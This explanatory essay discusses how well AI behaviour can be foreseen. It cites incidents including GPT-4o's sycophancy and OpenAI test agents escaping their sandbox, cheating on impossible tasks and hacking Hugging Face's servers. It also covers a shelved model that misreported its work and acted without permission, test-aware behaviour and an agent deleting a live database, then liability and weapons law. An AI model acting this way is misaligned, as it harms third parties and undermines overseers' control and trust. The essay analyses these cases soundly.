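Surveys ask people what they think of AI systems in general. For a 2022 study, Doyle and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. They first asked the experts for the three biggest challenges in adopting AI and the three main issues of trust, then sorted the 248 concepts in the replies into 33 groups. "Predictability of AI Behaviour" was among the 22 top-ranked terms, along with reliability, transparency and users' understanding of what AI can do. The published list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show whether the experts considered predictability more important than the other terms.

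The public has a similar worry. In a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, more than 80,000 people took part, and they cited unreliability more often than any other concern.

Neither result shows how well anyone can forecast an AI system's behaviour. A forecast has to be specific enough to check against what happens, for example that a chatbot will get a particular tax question right. "AI is unreliable" is too general to check. Two people may both give that answer in a survey even though only one of them knows which replies to double-check. People may also give it because of a single bad experience or a news story.

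Knowing how often an AI system succeeds is not enough to predict where it will fail. Participants in the school maths experiment were almost exactly right about ChatGPT's overall success rate but wrong about where it would fail.

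## What deployed systems did that was not foreseen

The people in those experiments forecast answers to test questions, and little depended on the result. Developers forecast with more at stake when they decide whether to release a system or let it run. To judge such a forecast after something has gone wrong, it helps to know who forecast what before the system was used, what the system then did, and whether the information needed to foresee it was available at the time. These details come mostly from developers' own reports, which are thorough but not neutral.

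### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the older version on Monday.

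Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about things like maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who were given the model also seemed to like it. Experienced staff tried it by hand, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI weighed this unease against the good results and released the model. It did not announce the change because it expected users to find it subtle.

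None of the release tests measured flattery. The user trial was a poor substitute, because people often like being agreed with. The forecast that users would like the model may even have been right, but it should have been about whether the model would flatter them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. Testing each change separately could not have revealed the combined effect, and OpenAI did not test the combined model for flattery.

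Much of the information needed to foresee the problem was available. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. A test for flattery was also feasible, since OpenAI began adding one to its release process straight afterwards. The testers' unease is weaker evidence that the problem was foreseeable, because "slightly off" is too vague to identify what would go wrong, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel the same way about updates that turn out fine.

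### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had planned for this. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask a remote operator to confirm that they are making the safest choice. Waymo had added these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

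Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up and the cars waited in the road. More than 1,500 of them stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing about the blackout. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. The county transport authority, SFCTA, says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

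Waymo's own account supports the view that the cars did what the company intended but that the combined effect was unexpected. The cars were designed to stop and request help, and the trouble came from how many did so at once.

Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can handle 70 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly have to wait, but if 100 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes nearly nine minutes to reach an operator. The request rates are invented, but they show why smaller outages were a poor guide to a large one, since there is almost no sign of these delays until requests exceed the operators' capacity.

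Waymo's cars had few problems early in the blackout, Chinmay Jain of Waymo testified at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Stalled robotaxis then blocked one another, according to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Nobody could have known the date of the fire, but Waymo knew its own rule, the size of its fleet and the number of operators it had. Jain said that the company analyses demand for remote help in detail and can increase supply to match. If so, its forecasts apparently did not cover an outage on this scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Even thorough testing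 of a single car would not have revealed it.

Waymo's safety statistics would not have revealed this problem either. The company says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, but a crash count doesn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stationary car.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI still needed to predict the model's behavior before running it, because its actions could affect people outside the company if the test environment failed to contain them.

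OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, so it was relying on the test setting for protection. The table compares what OpenAI expected of that setting with what happened. It draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's longer technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators are from METR and one is from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

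| What OpenAI expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each agent would work in isolation | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents would have no open access to the internet | Some got past the controls, and others used what they had found |
| The setting, which OpenAI had tested, would hold | Agents exploited flaws that were previously unknown |
| The effects would stay inside OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in an attack on another company and ran code on 41 of its servers |

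Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for information about that program.

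The assumption was wrong. OpenAI says its scoring program made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. A forecaster who expected the agents to do only what would raise their scores would not have predicted the attack.

OpenAI had some of the information it needed to anticipate the problem. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The managers handling the July problem had not realized that agents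 were communicating on this scale. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

Someone with all these signals could have forecast that agents would get out of the test setting again, but forecasting what they would do next was much harder. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she was wrong about when she started work on the case. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they were trying to steal the answers. She misjudged the scale and purpose of the break-in even though she knew it had happened, so probably few people could have predicted either beforehand. But even without those details, a fair chance that agents would reach the internet again was reason enough for OpenAI to wait before restarting the tests.

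Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the next developer whose model does this will find it harder to say the behavior was unforeseen.

### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for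 staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

The model had also become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult. That is usually welcome, but an agent that keeps going is also more likely to do things its user has not allowed.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a forecast, so nobody can check whether the forecast was right. The model might have done serious damage, or its users might only have complained about an overeager assistant. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because the successor is a different model, its record will not show whether the forecast was right.

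After the problem with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, OpenAI promised to let concerns such as deception block a release even when user trials look good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. It was probably also easier than the decision on GPT-4o, because the tests had identified particular kinds of misbehaviour, while the people who tried GPT-4o could report only a vague feeling.

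### Why behaviour in tests may not carry over to use

Tests justify holding a model back only if they help predict how it will behave in use. They may not, partly because users' requests differ from the test cases. Two tests can even give different results about which of two models is safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

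The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got the opposite ranking in simulated cyberattacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the situations were different, but someone with only OpenAI's figure would have expected GPT-6 Astra to stay within its limits almost every time.

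Much smaller differences can matter too, such as a customer writing "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription", or a database returning its columns in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness to such changes by dividing its accuracy after the change by its accuracy before, so an agent that drops from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. They also list agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use, such as Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

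The way people use a model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that would only be a nuisance in a conversation about spreadsheets can harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

Safeguards also affect how a model behaves. After the break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Tests without these safeguards can therefore greatly overstate the risk to ChatGPT's users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without them, so the lower figure did not apply to that attack.

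Tests of one copy also give little evidence about how many copies will behave when they run together. An escape too rare to show up in trials with single agents may happen when 1,200 run at once. Probably only a few will get out if the agents cannot communicate, but if they can, every agent can use the first one's discovery. Waymo's cars caused trouble for one another without communicating, because they all depended on the same operators and the same streets.

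A model may detect from its prompt or surroundings that it is being tested. AISI warned that this could have affected some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the simulated attacks. The direction of the effect is hard to determine. Forecasts will be too optimistic if a model behaves better when it detects a test, but too pessimistic if it treats a simulated attack as harmless. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

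Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating deployment with the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Such a simulation is a better guide to how a model will behave in coding work in the near future than to how it will behave with a new kind of customer.

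### What incident records leave out

People usually write reports about AI systems when the systems have done harm or caused alarm. If a self-driving car gets through a dark junction safely in a way that no engineer foresaw, probably nobody will report it. AlphaGo's move 37 is an exception because it came in a famous match with expert commentators. We therefore cannot tell from incident records what share of surprises are harmful.

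Many harmful surprises go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October 2026 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A count of incidents made before that review would have been much too low. A rise in reported incidents may likewise mean only that developers are searching harder.

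Even when an incident is well documented, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to release. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused mainly on one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

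Reports of failures seldom include how many times the system was used. Waymo gives an unusually helpful figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals, but not the number of requests for help its cars made. OpenAI doesn't say in how many conversations the updated GPT-4o flattered someone. Without such figures, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether a forecast that failures would be rare was wrong.

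Looking only at failures also makes warnings seem more reliable than they were. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 updates and its testers feel uneasy about 100 of them. Four of those 100 turn out badly, as does one of the other 900. An investigator who examines only the five failures will find that testers were uneasy about four of them, and may conclude that the developer ignored clear warnings. But when the developer had to decide whether to release an update, testers' unease meant only a 4 per cent chance of trouble. That is still far higher than the roughly 0.1 per cent for the other updates, and could justify a delay if the trouble would be serious.

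### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome affects an investigator's judgement of what was foreseeable, even when the records are complete. Kamin and Rachlinski demonstrated this effect in a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, which asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. One group considered the evidence before any flood, as if at an administrative hearing, and three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Another group considered parallel evidence after a flood, as if at a trial, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking precautions. Instructions designed to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

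Anyone reading about the Hugging Face break-in today is in the position of the second group. The alarm of 27 June stands out because the reader knows what happened in July. To judge the staff who let the run continue, the reader would need to know how many similar alarms the staff had seen come to nothing.

OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account, published the same day, says "should have". The second wording implies that an earlier response was reasonable to expect, not just possible.

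OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system did not run on these tests. When OpenAI later searched the agents' records, it tuned its monitoring to the types of behaviour the investigation had uncovered. The result shows that someone who knew what to look for could have detected the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the monitoring available in June would have caught it.

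Cotra's list of mistaken assumptions is more convincing than most recollections, because hindsight normally leads people to think they knew all along. But she also wrote it afterwards, and a dated forecast written before the release would be better evidence. If developers kept such forecasts for every release, including the ones that went well, investigators could check them for calibration and discrimination, as researchers do with an assessor.

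## How liability law and weapons law test foresight

After an accident, investigators seldom have a dated forecast to check, so a court has to reconstruct what somebody could have foreseen. Courts were doing this long before AI. A legal rule about foresight has to specify whose foresight counts, at what moment, and in how much detail, and areas of law differ on these points.

### The Wagon Mound and the kind of harm

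Roughly, a person is negligent if they harm someone by failing to take reasonable care. The leading case in English law on how far their liability extends began in 1951, when the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal fell onto cotton waste floating in the oil, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

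Under an older rule, careless people had to pay for every direct result of what they did, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in 1961. It held that the operator was not liable for the fire, because a reasonable person would have foreseen only that the oil would foul the wharf. Viscount Simonds, who gave the judgment, wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise." Liability therefore depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen at the time of the careless act.

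In liability law, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not its exact course. In 1963 the House of Lords ruled for a boy who was burned after he knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion that followed, but the workmen who left the lamps there could have foreseen that a child might get burned.

The result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In a 1964 case, a lid slid into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. The splash could obviously have burned someone, but it hurt nobody. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the vat erupt and burn a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

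Whether an AI accident counts as foreseeable will also depend on how broadly the harm is described. If the kind of harm is "harm from an AI mistake", every AI accident is foreseeable and the test excludes nothing. Hardly any accident is foreseeable if the kind of harm is "a crash caused by low sun on a wet barrier". A description such as "a collision in poor visibility" falls between the two and matches what a developer can learn from tests.

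Under that approach, a developer can be negligent even if nobody could have forecast the system's exact output. If tests show that a chatbot sometimes gets drug doses wrong, its developer can foresee that someone may overdose, without knowing who. Skipping tests that a reasonable developer would have run would be no excuse. A developer whose agents have escaped from one test setting can also foresee that they may break into somebody's computers, even if it cannot foresee whose or why.

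A small chance of harm can be enough to make someone liable. The owners of two other ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately, with different evidence about what the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known. In 1967 the Privy Council found in their favour. It held that the engineer should have realised there was a slight risk of fire and had no good reason to run it, since keeping the oil on board would have cost nothing. A developer that discovers a rare but serious failure and could prevent it at little expense is in a similar position.

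### The robot and the pushchair

Even when a kind of harm was foreseeable, the victim has to prove what went wrong. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary case to show how hard this can be. A fleet of robots is cleaning a pedestrian street when one of them drives into a colourful pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The collision damages the pushchair and slightly injures the baby.

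The robot's vision system may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or a hacker may have taken control of the robot. The vision software may also have had a recent update meant to stop the robot avoiding obstacles that weren't there. Suppose the old version avoided anything it was at least 50 per cent sure was an obstacle, and the new version requires 70 per cent. If the robot was 60 per cent sure about the pushchair, it would have stopped with the old version but not with the new one.

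If the update was to blame, the parents would still have to prove it, and that would be harder than proving the harm was foreseeable. Anyone who raises such a threshold can foresee that the robot will miss more real obstacles, including some with people in them. But the parents could sue the robot's manufacturer, the supplier of the vision software, or the city or contractor that runs the fleet, and each can blame the others.

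An expert with access to the robot's logs might find that the pushchair was missing from its list of detected objects and that its sensors were working normally. That suggests a vision failure, but it does not rule out that the pushchair's brake was off and the pushchair rolled into the robot's path. The expert may also be unable to trace the failure to a particular input.

The defendant can also use the robot's unpredictability. The same robot might have stopped in slightly different light, so re-enacting the accident may not reproduce it. The manufacturer could present its stopping in other light as evidence that it works, but this is a weak argument because a robot that misses pushchairs only in certain light is still dangerous in that light.

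Fernández Llorca and colleagues compare three kinds of liability. With *fault-based liability*, the parents have to prove that somebody was careless. With *product liability*, they have to prove that the robot was defective, but not that anyone was careless. With *strict liability* for a dangerous activity, they only have to prove that the danger led to the harm. The paper concludes that the law should make it easier for victims of AI systems to prove their case.

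### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's foresight matters much less than in negligence, because the court assesses the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. The court must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The directive's recitals, which give the reasons for the rules, state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour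 should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The maker of Matthias's robot dog would therefore probably have to compensate the child it ran into, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would learn to gallop. The executive who missed his meeting because of the lift would get nothing, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

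The court must consider which uses were reasonably foreseeable. According to the recitals, these include some misuse, such as that caused by a machine operator's lapse of concentration or by the way children behave. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the instructions.

The directive also covers some defects that arise after a product goes on sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after that point. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still update a car keeps control of it, perhaps for years after the sale.

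If an update or continued learning substantially changes a product, the recitals treat the product as new from that moment. Safety laws may define which changes are substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also alters or increases the danger.

The parents in the pushchair case would find it easier to prove their claim under these rules. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the robot's logs, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and driving into a stationary pushchair might well count as one. If the case is still too complex to prove, the parents may need to show only that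 a defect was likely and that it was a likely cause of the injury. They do not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Liability without fault also gives manufacturers a reason to improve their forecasts. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance of causing two million euros of harm, and a 50,000 euro test would reveal the fault in time for a cheap repair. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm regardless of fault, it saves about 150,000 euros on average by running the test. A manufacturer liable only for negligence may instead skip the test and hope that a court will not blame it for doing so.

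### What science could have discovered

Product liability law reintroduces foresight through a defence based on the state of knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, so a small firm cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research.

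The relevant period can again extend beyond the sale. Suppose a car goes on sale in 2027. A paper published in 2028 shows that low sun on wet barriers blinds its type of camera, and in 2029 the car crashes for that reason. If the manufacturer could still update the car in 2029, the recitals suggest that it cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the problem in 2027. The article itself refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer could dispute this reading.

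The defence's usefulness to AI companies depends on what counts as the defect. A manufacturer could say that nobody could have discovered this particular combination of sun, rain and barrier. The injured person could reply that the defect is the camera's general tendency to fail in unfamiliar light, which engineers have known about for years. The second description seems better because it is closer to how courts describe kinds of harm in negligence. If courts adopt it, the defence will seldom succeed for a system that fails on inputs unlike its training data. Courts have not yet ruled on this point because the directive is too new.

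Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention that an EU expert group proposed in 2019 that this defence should not be available for systems that keep learning. The European Union kept the defence but lets member states exclude it, either by keeping existing national rules or by introducing new ones for specific categories of product.

### Misuse that a provider has to anticipate

Liability rules apply after someone has suffered harm, while the EU's 2024 AI Act requires some companies to forecast possible harms beforehand. The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

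The provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of both normal use and such misuse, and take measures against them. It must keep doing this throughout the system's life, using what it learns from the system's record in use. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

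For example, a company might sell a program that ranks job applications and expect recruiters to read every application. The company can foresee that some busy recruiters will reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It can recognize this risk and design the program to reduce it without knowing which applicants will lose out.

Deliberate abuse is harder to classify. The recitals to the product liability directive limit unintended but foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's definition has no such limit, so it can cover a user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime, if the trick was reasonably foreseeable. Under the directive, a manufacturer may still be liable when a criminal exploits a weakness that makes its product defective.

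### Judging an attack before it starts

The law of war also requires forecasts. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The people who plan or decide on the attack must make this judgement beforehand, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent while it is under way that the harm would be excessive. Others later assess the original judgement by the information reasonably available at the time, not by how many people died.

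An autonomous weapon complicates this because it selects its targets after activation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the attack begins at activation, since that is the last point at which a person has to act. The commander must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. That judgment must account for any relevant changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

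How well a commander can foresee whether a target will remain lawful to attack depends on the type of target. If a weapon searches for enemy warships for six hours, a warship will still be a military target at the end. A lorry that carries ammunition at noon may carry refugees at two o'clock, and a soldier who is fighting at noon may be trying to surrender. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on how long and where a weapon operates, which would leave the commander with fewer possibilities to foresee.

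The requirement that every possible strike be lawful is too strict if read literally. If a weapon makes ten strikes and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target, the chance that all ten do is about 82 per cent. Few weapons could be guaranteed never to hit the wrong thing, and nor could a soldier with a rifle. The requirement makes more sense as a duty to consider every kind of strike the weapon might make and to accept only the kinds that would be lawful. The commander would still have to judge whether the remaining chance of error was acceptable.

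### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because of their design or manner of use. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest.

The 2026 paper gives the legal reasoning behind the first ban. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output users cannot predict is "tantamount to blind firing". It adds that weapons based on machine learning would probably fail this test if they keep learning during an attack or operate in complex swarms whose behaviour can be described only by probabilities.

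The fact that a weapon's behavior can be predicted only in probabilities does not, by itself, seem to be a good reason to ban it. Gunners cannot say exactly where a shell will land, but they can judge an attack if they know how widely shells tend to scatter around the aim point and which buildings lie within that area. A forecast for a swarm could be equally useful if it came from realistic tests and covered the kinds of target the swarm might choose. Such a forecast is harder to make because a swarm might attack a type of target that nobody had considered, whereas a shell's errors are nearly all misses around the aim point.

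Russia and the United States have argued in earlier talks that existing law is sufficient. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and already prohibits some of them. If so, a treaty that bans unpredictable weapons would partly repeat rules that states must already follow. The ICRC replies that developers and users need to know exactly where the limits are, and that bans work best before a weapon is in wide use, as with blinding lasers. But the proposed wording adds little clarity, because "sufficiently" doesn't specify how predictable a weapon has to be.

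### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to decide, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review is a forecast that the state makes before any commander has the weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that such reviews need to consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If those circumstances change, the state has to seek legal advice again. After a review, commanders may assume that the weapon is lawful within the limits the review set. They still have to judge each attack, but they don't have to repeat the tests.

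Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a system reaches its answers. The system may have been right for the wrong reasons, which could later make it disastrously wrong. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they may need to set minimum levels for different uses. A decision to use nuclear weapons, for example, might require complete confidence.

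He also wants testers to have a list of everything that could make a system go wrong, and to test for each item. Taddeo and colleagues maintain that nobody can account for every error that might emerge. If they are right, such a list is probably impossible. A more realistic review would test for the likely causes of failure, restrict the weapon to conditions like those in the tests, and require a new review whenever the weapon behaves unexpectedly in use.

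People make mistakes too, so a reviewer who rejects a weapon for being fallible should consider whether soldiers would do better without it. Boothby accepts this comparison but points out that we can usually work out why a person made a mistake and learn from it, which may not be possible with an AI system. He also doubts that a state fighting for its survival would give up a decisive weapon because nobody could explain how it works.

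### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

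The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

The countries did agree to develop an international instrument over the next two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. For now, only the existing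 rules on weapons and attacks apply to such weapons.

### The moment that each rule chooses

| Rule | Whose foresight counts | At what moment | What they have to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the defendant's position | When the defendant acts | The kind of harm |
| EU product liability | Mostly nobody's, but the court considers foreseeable use | Until the product leaves the manufacturer's control | How people will use the product |
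| State-of-knowledge defence | Anyone with the most advanced accessible knowledge | At sale, and probably while the manufacturer keeps control | That the defect exists |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Before release and throughout the system's life | The risks of normal use and likely misuse |
| Weapons review | The state | When it develops or acquires the weapon | Whether intended use would be lawful |
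| Rules on attacks | Whoever plans or decides on the attack | Before the attack, with a duty to stop it later if necessary | Expected civilian harm and, for the ICRC, every possible strike |

The rules on attacks most strongly support using foresight at deployment as the test, because they concern a single use of a weapon and the person who has to decide on it. Negligence law also supports this test when the careless act is releasing or using a system. If the carelessness was in the design, a court will consider what the designer could have foreseen when designing the system. None of these rules requires anyone to foresee a system's exact output, so a defendant cannot escape liability just by showing that nobody could have foreseen it.

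The EU's rules depart from the test when a manufacturer can update the system. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product can continue to learn about it and correct it, so it makes sense to hold the manufacturer responsible for what it could have discovered after release. The rules fit the view that each update is a new deployment, but they go further because a manufacturer can also be liable for an update it failed to make.

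Liability without fault departs from the foresight test for a different reason. Foresight matters when a court decides whether somebody made a bad choice, but an injured person needs compensation whether or not anyone did. A family injured when their car crashes in fog may be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone could have predicted the crash. But the right to compensation would not have helped them decide beforehand whether to drive or take the train.
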